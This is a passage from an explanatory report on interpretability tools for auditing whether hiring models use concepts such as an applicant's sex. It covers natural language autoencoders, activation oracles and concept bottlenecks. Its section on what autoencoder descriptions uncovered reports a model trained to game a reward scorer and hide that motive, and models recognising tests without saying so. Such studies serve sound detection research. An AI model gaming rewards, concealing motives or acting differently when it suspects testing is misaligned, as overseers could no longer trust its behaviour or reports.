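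A developer with a probe but no dictionary can use amnesic probing. This method deletes the direction the probe reads, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe can detect the concept. If the model's decisions then change more than they do after deleting the same number of random directions, the model was probably using something the developer deleted. That could be a correlated concept, such as occupation, rather than the one the probe was trained to detect.

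Interventions on a dictionary have to allow for the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Write h for the activation, D for the directions, z for their strengths, b for the constant vector and e for the leftover:

h = b + Dz + e

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that changes the strengths from z to z′ and keeps the leftover:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Take the earlier activation (2.0, 0.3), with a "sport" feature of strength 2.0 along (1, 0) and a leftover of (0, 0.3). Suppose the model's score for "interview" is 0.1 times the first number plus 2 times the second:

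| Edit | Activation | Score for "interview" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2.0, 0.3) | 0.8 |
| Remove "sport" and keep the leftover | (0, 0.3) | 0.6 |
| Remove "sport" and drop the leftover | (0, 0) | 0.0 |
| Keep "sport" and drop the leftover | (2.0, 0) | 0.2 |

Removing "sport" lowers the score by 0.2, but a developer who also dropped the leftover would report an effect of 0.8. The developer could catch this mistake by dropping the leftover without changing any feature, as in the last row. The mistake could be serious in a real model, since GPT-4 predicted text far worse when a dictionary's reconstruction replaced its activations.

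Even when an edit keeps the leftover, steering can push a feature far beyond its normal range and produce activations that never occur on real text. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest using strengths that occur naturally, comparing the edit with a random one of the same size, and measuring side effects on other tasks.

A feature's effects may also differ from what its label suggests. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a feature that makes the model write words associated with reputation, though no simple description covers the texts that activate it. Among the features tested, those whose labels had lower fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects that were easier to describe. A developer that discarded every feature with a low score might therefore lose some whose effects it could have explained.

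### When a successful edit misleads

Some edits work even with partly random dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues replaced feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. On a score that combines both requirements, ordinary dictionaries got 0.72, dictionaries held near random directions got 0.73, and completely random directions got between 0.57 and 0.62. For each dictionary, a training procedure selected which features to replace, so a successful edit shows that some combination of features can produce the change, but not that any one of them represents "located in France".

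Lamsiyah and colleagues use activations of three numbers to show how an edit can change a model's output through a route the model does not normally use, a problem that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. To apply the example to job screening, suppose a woman's application gives (2, 0, 1), a man's gives (0, 0, 0), and the model's output is the second number plus the third. The output is 1 for the woman and 0 for the man. The first number tracks sex but does not affect the output. The second can affect the output but is zero for both applicants, so the difference comes only from the third.

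Now suppose the developer's direction for sex is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The woman's activation extends 1.41 along it and the man's extends 0. Giving the man's activation the woman's value produces:

(0, 0, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (1, 1, 0)

output = 1 + 0 = 1

The man's application now gets the woman's output because the edit took a difference in the number that the model ignores and wrote part of it into the number that is normally zero. The third number did not change. The new output is therefore not proof that the model uses this direction. Swapping the first and second numbers separately reveals the problem, because neither swap changes the output.

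In a version of the same example, the swap could make a fair model look biased. If the third number were 0 for both applicants, the model would give them the same output, yet the swap would still raise the man's output to 1. Lamsiyah and colleagues do not claim that all dictionaries have this fault. A developer can guard against it by also changing the cues to the applicant's sex in the application itself. If the internal swap changed the model's decisions but changing the application did not, the swap would be suspect.

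### When removing a used concept changes nothing

Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose a screening model takes one point off an application's score if at least one of two features is active, one that detects women's names and another that detects women's sports. If an application contains both cues, the penalty remains unless the developer removes both features. A developer that tested them separately would report that neither affects this application, although together they lowered its score.

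Yavuz's experiments suggest that this can happen in real models, since either of two separate groups of neurons was often enough to change an answer. Features with the same or similar labels are good candidates for removing together. Removing larger groups does more incidental damage, so the developer should compare the result with removing the same number of random features that are active about as often. An entry that reports no effect should list the combinations the developer tried.

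### Grading the evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence separately for four kinds of claim:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The label describes the feature | Selected activating examples | The label predicts activity on new passages, both active and inactive | It also survives near misses and separates the feature from similar ones |
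| The feature predicts something | A correlation in the training data | It predicts well on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | It works in other settings with reliable probabilities, a fair comparison and checks for confounding |
| The feature has a role in the model's mechanism | It is active at the same time, or an edit without adequate controls changes behaviour | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Changes in meaning, controls for the leftover and tests of other routes support the claim |
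| Editing the feature controls behaviour | A few successful examples | The edit beats a baseline, with other abilities checked | It beats matched alternatives, with tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

For the hypothetical entry "the applicant is a woman", the evidence might look like this:

| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The label is right | Ten applications that activate the feature, all containing "she" | A judge using the label predicts activity on 1,000 new applications from women and men | The judge is also right about men who worked at women's shelters and women whose only cue is netball, and can tell the feature from "the text mentions women" |
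| The feature identifies women | It separates women from men in the applications used to select it | It does so on new applications, and the developer reports how an ordinary probe compares | It still does so for new jobs and new kinds of cue, among applicants with the same occupation |
| The model acts on it | The feature is often active when the model answers "reject" | Swapping in the strength from matching men's applications changes interview rates as predicted | The effect remains when the developer keeps the leftover, exceeds that of random edits, agrees with changing the cues in the text, and comes with tests of other routes |
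| Neutralising it reduces the gap between women and men | Three rejected women get interviews | The gap shrinks more than after an instruction to ignore sex, and the model still recognises relevant skills | The edit beats other ways of choosing and changing directions, works with other employers' prompts, and does not create a gap by race |

One overall grade would hide differences between the rows. A feature page with a machine-written label and a good score on unseen passages is moderate evidence that the label is accurate, but no evidence that the model acts on the feature. Karvonen and Marks's résumé experiment gives at least moderate evidence that the models act on race and gender, because a targeted edit reduced the gaps as predicted. That experiment did not depend on a dictionary label.

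The evidence a reader needs depends on what they are deciding. An employer that wants to reduce bias could rely on strong evidence in the last row, even if the edit worked through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A regulator deciding whether the unedited model had discriminated because of this concept would need the evidence in the row above.

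## Could free-text descriptions of activations replace a fixed list?

A developer who uses dictionaries, probes or neurons is limited to a fixed set of directions with short labels. The developer could instead disclose a tool that describes any activation in ordinary sentences, so nobody would have to choose the concepts in advance. An auditor could run it on the netball player's application, at the token where the model gives its verdict, and see whether the description mentions that she is a woman.

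In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes a model's activations in free text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for three Claude models and used them to look for problems in new models.

### From an activation to words and back

An NLA works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the code in the middle is English text instead of feature strengths. It consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's vector, and writes four or five snippets about the activation. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and estimates the activation from the snippets.

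Plain copies write nonsense because they have never received a later layer's activation as input. Anthropic therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.

Then the two train together. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to reduce its own errors. A penalty for drifting from the original writing style keeps the text readable. As with dictionaries, researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

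variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance from activation to reconstruction) / (average squared distance from activation to mean activation)

If the first average were 0.15 and the second 0.5, the score would be 0.7. The NLAs for Claude scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second. Neither the score nor the reward depends on whether the description is true.

### What the descriptions have uncovered

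Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue. The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in four other languages. They suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while the replies had not, and later found training data like this.

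They also edited descriptions to see whether this would change the model's behaviour. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description already mentions a rabbit before the model starts that line. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model then produced rhymes with "mouse" or "house".

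In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the edited state affects the choice, but argue that it could represent the instructions, or a tendency towards one output, instead of a belief about rewards.

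NLAs also suggest that models recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. This happened in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive coding, where Claude never mentioned a test, on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1 percent of real conversations. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness raised or lowered this rate as expected, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would respond in the same way, so the label "believes it is being tested" could still be wrong.

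The researchers tested whether an automated audit could find a motive they already knew about. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in the system scoring its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this motive. An AI auditor with no access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of runs with an NLA, and in under 3 percent with only other tools. The NLA clearly helped, but the auditor still missed the motive in most runs.

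The most relevant result for hiring comes from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked to identify the native language of the writers of English essays. It usually did better when it read natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. A screening model might likewise pick up an applicant's first language without being able to report it when asked. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the descriptions may add less for stronger models.

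### How often are the descriptions false?

NLAs often confabulate, or invent details. One description of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* that Anthropic measured its Opus 4.6 NLA's claims as right 64 percent of the time about a text's theme, 28 percent about particular people or things, and 24 percent about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because those are more often true.

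Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. But a different model answered questions about the text from the same descriptions with 79 to 86 percent accuracy, so they also contained a lot of correct information.

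These error rates don't measure how often a description is wrong about the model. If the model inferred from "netball" that the applicant was a woman, a description that said so would be correct about the model, but Lek and colleagues' test could count it as unsupported because the application doesn't state it. An auditor couldn't confirm the description by checking the application, and there is no independent record of what the model represents.

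Better reconstruction does not guarantee better descriptions. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs by Anthropic's method, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found it roughly constant. Zhang and Turner replaced the plausible guesses used in the first stage of training with deliberately false ones. The resulting NLA explained almost as much of the variance as a normal one (68 versus 70 percent), even though 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible, compared with 92.4 percent of the normal one's. Both NLAs were for a small Qwen model and learned from a fifth of the documents Anthropic used, so NLAs for larger models or trained on more documents may do better.

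This can happen partly because the snippet about the last token supplies most of the information used to reconstruct the activation. An NLA trained with only that snippet explained 67 percent of the variance. False claims can also carry information if they vary with the text in a regular way. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a description can identify an activation without explaining it, much as a number plate identifies a car without describing it.

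Lek and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out two directions, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the ordinary reward gives the description no credit. Their version, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing down the possible activations. The table gives the percentage of claims that the text did not support:

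| Model | Anthropic's NLA | Retrained by Anthropic's method | Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 | 84 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 | 78 | 61 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | None tested | 81 | 73 |

Bazzani and Mossing instead had a judge model reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims, but mainly by becoming vague. For example, it described one text as an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation, likely university setting". Using the judge only in a short final phase improved accuracy with little extra vagueness. A rule that set a minimum accuracy for descriptions would also have to guard against vagueness, because a description such as "this is a job application" could be accurate but disclose very little.

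### Asking a question about an activation

A regulator who already knows what to ask could use a reader, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained one for *LatentQA* (2024), using activations from conversations in which an instruction determined the correct answer. For example, if a model is instructed to discuss quantum mechanics, the reader can learn to answer a question about the conversation's topic from the activations alone.

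Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on a wider mix of tasks, with about a million examples. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. By comparison, the second stage of training an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took 576 GPU-hours. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how an auditor might use an oracle. The researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and compared the scores for the two answers. They also asked with the options reversed, in case the oracle was biased towards whichever came last.

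The question itself can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 percent, and that the oracles confidently made up answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. If asked whether the applicant is a woman, the oracle could recover the word "netball" and infer her sex from it. A "yes" would then show only that her sex could be decoded from the activation. An NLA's verbalizer could make the same inference, although no question prompts it to.

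Neither kind of reader has helped much in explaining why a model behaved as it did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours and measured how they changed when the prompt changed. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent asked to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour did no better with an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone.

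The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly linked that part of the prompt to it in only 0.6 percent of cases. A description of the screening model could also mention "women's sport" and "weak candidate" without showing that one led to the other. The agent could only read activations, so the result isn't evidence against using a description to choose an intervention.

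### Reading out single words

The Jacobian lens, the tool that Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved, needs no second language model. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It averages the effects of small changes at one layer on the model's final vectors, using 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final vector / small change in activation)

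word scores = W × normalise(J × activation)

Here J is a grid of numbers, and W is the grid the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each word or piece of a word. The highest-scoring words are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a fictional character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked near the top, although "disclaimer" never appeared in the transcripts and "fictional" rarely did.

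Each word has its own direction, so researchers can test whether that direction affects the model's behavior. In one experiment, they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted. Its dishonesty score then fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a separate test where nobody interrupted it. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while removing them from the original model had no effect. This is good evidence that the trained model used those directions as a group.

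The lens comes closer to an inventory than an NLA does, because a developer could publish the lens's directions as a list. But the list would contain every word in the model's vocabulary, whether or not the model used that concept in hiring. The lens also misses most of what the model represents, and its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey added a correction from the R-lens, another variant that works better in early layers. They also filtered out words they considered spurious, and an auditor would want to know which words they removed.

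Many concepts take more than one word to name. The lens may show only "black" for the concept "black hole" when the prompt is about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, which has the model complete each such fragment into possible phrases. The method then puts each phrase in a standard prompt to get a direction for it, and ranks the phrases by how well their directions match the original activation.

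On 2,400 prompts for each of five models, the intended phrase reached the top ten 36.6 percent of the time with the Jacobian lens and 54.5 percent with the R-lens. When Gong and colleagues added that phrase to the list of candidates, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model and lens. The main difficulty is therefore getting the right phrase onto the list. A regulator who already wanted to know about "maternity leave" could add it. Gong and colleagues caution that a model may reach an answer without representing the phrase they expected, so a miss does not always mean the tool failed.

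### What does it mean if a description omits a concept?

A description that doesn't mention the applicant's sex is weak evidence that the model didn't represent it. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA's descriptions mentioned that suspicion. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand. If a model represented a concept at 10 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 would miss it about 90 percent of the time. But even descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it, so sampling was not the only problem.

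Describing every token would take a lot of compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so a 500-token application would produce about 250,000 tokens of description for a single layer. What the descriptions include also depends on the layer. In the audit of Haiku 3.5, descriptions from an NLA for a later layer included some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

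Readers can also miss particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports such blind spots in oracles trained on the activations of specially trained models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that some information may be impossible for a model to put into words, such as the secret phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour. If a reader doesn't mention an applicant's sex, an auditor should first test it on applications that state the sex outright, as with a probe that finds nothing.

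A developer could still use a reader to find candidates for an inventory, as it could with a dictionary. It could have the reader describe activations from thousands of job applications, have another model group the recurring themes, and look for a direction that corresponds to each theme. If "career break" kept appearing in the descriptions for rejected applications, the developer could neutralise that direction and measure the change in interview rates.

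## Could a model be built so that its concepts are known?

Dictionaries, probes and activation readers all search a finished model for its concepts. A developer could avoid the search by choosing the concepts first and building a model that has to decide from them. Koh and colleagues proposed this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the model, g, looks at an input x, such as an X-ray, and scores concepts that a doctor would recognise, such as bone spurs. The other part, f, receives only those scores and predicts how severe the arthritis is:

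prediction = f(g(x))

For job screening, g might score each application from 0 to 1 on three concepts, and f might combine them like this:

total = 2 × relevant experience + 1.5 × required qualification + 1 × clear writing − 3

The tool outputs "interview" if the total is above zero. If the netball player scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, her total is 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 3 = 0.3, so she gets an interview.

This tool works like the lender's scorecard, except that a neural network awards the points. The developer could write its inventory by copying out the formula. The inventory would have three entries, and each weight would give the size and direction of that concept's effect. Two teams would produce the same list, and an auditor could recompute every decision. Anyone with the formula could also work out how a different score would change one person's result. If the netball player had scored 0.4 for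 experience, her total would have been −0.1 and the tool would have rejected her.

### How a concept score can hide another concept

The formula doesn't include sex as a variable, but g is a neural network that takes the whole application as input, and its scores can carry information that the concepts' names don't describe. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose the developer trained the tool on past hiring decisions that favoured men. After training, g could give men who write clearly 0.9 for clear writing, and women who write equally well 0.55. The netball player's total would fall to −0.05 and the tool would reject her, while a man with an otherwise identical application would get an interview. Both writing scores are above 0.5, so both count as "yes", and the developer could truthfully report that the tool always recognises clear writing. The inventory would still look complete, with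 the same three entries, but it would not show the discrimination.

A model can rely entirely on leakage instead of the named concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes data designed so that knowing the concept doesn't help predict the answer. The models still predicted the answer accurately, and leakage occurred even with empty concepts.

How much leaks depends partly on how the developer trains the two parts. Joint training adjusts g and f together, which rewards g for any score that improves the final prediction. In independent training, g learns to match people's concept labels and f learns from the labels themselves, so neither part can adapt to the other. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says this method keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to lower accuracy, because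 f learns from correct labels and then receives g's scores, including its errors. Sequential training is a compromise that trains g first and then trains f on g's scores. This reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. If g were less confident about women's applications, for example, f could learn to use the lower scores.

Another remedy, according to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), is to turn each score into a yes or no. In the example, the netball player and the matching man would both get 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 1.5 each. Bias could still enter if the tool answered "no" for women who do write clearly, but comparing error rates for women and men would reveal it. However, the tool could no longer distinguish a barely relevant career from an ideal one.

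*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes changing the training. An ordinary bottleneck is trained to predict the concept from its internal representation, but this doesn't prevent the representation from containing other information. The proposed version is also trained to predict the representation from the concept, which is difficult if the representation contains much else.

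### Measuring leakage

The usual measures compare a predicted concept with its true value:

concept-task leakage = information about the answer in the predicted concept − information about the answer in its true value

Inter-concept leakage is a similar measure of what two predicted concepts reveal about each other beyond what their true values do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck had a concept-task leakage of 0.052, and the leakiest design had 0.108. A design called ECBM had only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A regulator who set a maximum for leakage would therefore approve the one model of the four whose listed concepts do not determine its decisions. The rule would also have to require the developer to change the concept scores and check that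 the decisions change accordingly.

The estimate can also vary with the software that produces it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that their own measure was more stable with some classifiers than with others. They tested it mainly on synthetic data, where they could control how much information leaked.

For hiring, a regulator would care most about leakage of sex. The developer could have people rate a sample of applications for clear writing, then test whether a classifier guesses the applicant's sex better from the tool's scores than from those ratings. In the example, only the scores would reveal her sex. But if the raters also marked women down, the tool could reproduce their bias without the test showing any leakage.

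Some researchers think the field is too hostile to leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting a model to its named concepts can make it much less accurate, and that several designs therefore add a bypass, a separate route for information the concepts don't cover. Three concepts can't capture everything that matters in an engineer. For disclosure, though, a declared bypass is better than a leak through the "clear writing" concept, because the developer can measure how much the decision depends on the bypass.

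### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, converted small pretrained models into text classifiers with a bottleneck. ChatGPT listed concepts for each possible answer, and a model that measures similarity between texts scored every training text on every concept. The researchers then trained a layer to reproduce these scores and a final formula to choose the answer from them. With RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, accuracy was close to that of ordinary training:

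| Task | Concepts | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with corrected scores | Ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics (AG News) | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopaedia topics (DBpedia) | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction that closes the gap should worry a regulator. It uses the right answer for each training text and sets to zero any concept that ChatGPT had listed under a different answer. In a screening tool, "relevant experience" would be listed under the answer "interview". Every applicant the employer had rejected would then be scored as having no relevant experience, regardless of her actual experience, and the layer would learn a version of "experience" that included the employer's old preferences. Sun and colleagues present the correction as a way to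 fix scoring errors, and it probably does fix many, but some of the gain could still be leakage.

They also had people check each concept's name against the texts that activated it most strongly, but this would probably miss the problem.

### Steerling-8B

A general-purpose model needs far more than a few hundred concepts. The largest language model built around named concepts appears to be Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has 8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Kimi K2 Thinking, so it is far from frontier size. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), its design has about 33,000 "known" concepts with labels, about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that the model learned by itself, and a residual for whatever is left. (This residual is a bypass, and has nothing to do with the residual stream.)

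Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain how the concepts work. An ordinary transformer processes the text. A concept module then gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1, and each concept has its own vector. The model chooses its next word from the sum of these vectors, weighted by their activations, so every concept makes an exact contribution to the score of every word:

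contribution = activation × (concept's vector · word's vector)

If "formal refusals" had an activation of 0.9 and the product of the two vectors were 1.5, the concept would add 1.35 to the score of "reject". Setting the activation to zero would remove exactly that amount.

To teach the model its known concepts, Guide Labs labelled passages of the training text, but not individual tokens. Training therefore uses the probability that a concept appears at least once in a passage:

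probability for passage = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the concept's activations at each token. In a passage of three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.92. A high activation at one token is enough to match the label, but training doesn't ensure that it is the right token. On new text, the model detected known concepts with a score of 0.962; random guessing would score 0.5.

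The concept module supplies more than 84 percent of the contribution to each token, and the residual supplies the rest. Removing the residual after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 84 percent includes both known and discovered concepts, and the discovered ones, like the features of a dictionary, have no names until somebody labels them after training. Concepts named in advance could therefore account for well under 84 percent of a decision. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs argues that there is no single correct way to break down a finished model's activations. That presumably applies to Steerling-8B's discovered concepts too, since no labels fix what they mean.

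One critic, in a forum post about *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model to match concept labels might make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect. This seems too strong, because the concepts' contributions add up to the word scores, but a narrower version is harder to answer. The concept module comes after the whole transformer, so the model could infer the applicant's sex from "netball" and decide to reject her in earlier layers, then express that decision through the concept "formal refusals". The inventory would correctly show why the model wrote "reject", but not why it decided to reject her.

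### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI tried to make the earlier layers readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The researchers did not choose any concepts in advance, but hoped that having so few connections would force the model to keep its concepts separate.

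For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connections, that could do it. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it had nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and attention copied that information to the end of the text.

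The researchers understood another circuit well enough to predict a mistake. The model decided whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and cause an error. It did, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Few interpretability results pass a test like that. But the researchers hand-picked the three circuits they studied because they seemed simple, and each took about a day.

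Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how many of the weights in a weight-sparse model have a simple description. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters, and restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, this had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25 percent. On fresh text, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed, as did 9.6 percent in another sparse model and 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model still had no reliable short description.

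### What does the design cost?

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of the same ability. Better training methods and software could reduce this, but they think such models will probably never approach ordinary ones in efficiency, and they call building a frontier model this way infeasible. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for the same mechanisms in larger ordinary models. In the forum version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they suggest there may be a workable path to larger systems, but call the project a very ambitious bet.

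Guide Labs is much more optimistic about its own design. Ismail and colleagues trained models of three sizes with and without the concept module and compared them on five benchmarks. The accuracy curves almost overlapped, and the small gap stayed roughly constant as computation increased, which they call a "fixed tax". Steerling-8B had a higher average score on seven benchmarks than LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two models from 2023, despite using less computation. Guide Labs has an obvious interest in concluding that the module reduces accuracy only slightly, and nobody has shown that this holds at a hundred times the size.

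The two estimates are compatible because the designs change different parts of the model. Guide Labs left the transformer alone and added a module at the end, which adds little overhead but leaves the earlier layers unexplained. OpenAI constrained every layer, which adds much more overhead.

### Models that already exist

A rule that required every developer to use such designs would make most of them train new models. Guide Labs trains the transformer and the concept module together from the beginning, on text that already has concept labels. The developer of a finished frontier model would therefore have to label its training text and repeat the training, which is the most expensive part of its work.

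Gao and colleagues tried to get around this with what they call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A second test worked less well, and the models had only four layers. The researchers suggest using bridges for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, and hiring might qualify.

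A rule limited to hiring tools would be far easier to meet. A vendor with access to a model's weights could convert it into a classifier as Sun and colleagues did, in about the time ordinary fine-tuning takes. A vendor that rents a model through an interface could use an older method they describe, in which a language model answers a question about each concept and a simple formula combines the answers. This was impractical for their largest task, which would have needed about 267 million questions, but a thousand applications and ten concepts would need only 10,000. Their version of this method, which learned from only 1,000 texts per task, was 0.7 to 5.4 points less accurate than ordinary models.

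The answers could still leak the applicant's sex, since the model that rates her writing also reads that she plays netball. The vendor should at least ask the model the same questions about a matching application from a man and publish the difference in its answers for each concept.

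## How could a developer comply while revealing little?

Every method for finding a model's concepts leaves choices to the developer. A developer with something to hide could make those choices in its own favour, so that every entry in its inventory was true but a regulator still learned nothing about how the screening tool treats women.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from lending. Bob's model refuses Alice a loan, and she asks what would have changed the decision. Bob tells her she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. That is true, but she would also have got it if she had identified as male. Bob had said he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so he should have given her the second one. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation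 cherry-picked if the provider's own rule ranks another one higher.

A developer making an inventory of its model's concepts uses honest discretion if it chooses a method for reasons unrelated to the results and reports whatever the method finds. Choosing a method after seeing the results and presenting the choice as neutral deceives readers.

### Opposed interests

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations made after a decision fail when the explainer and the reader have opposing interests. When a decision can be explained in several ways, engineers debugging their own model benefit from comparing the explanations, but a bank that expects a refused applicant to sue has no reason to pick the one that would help her.

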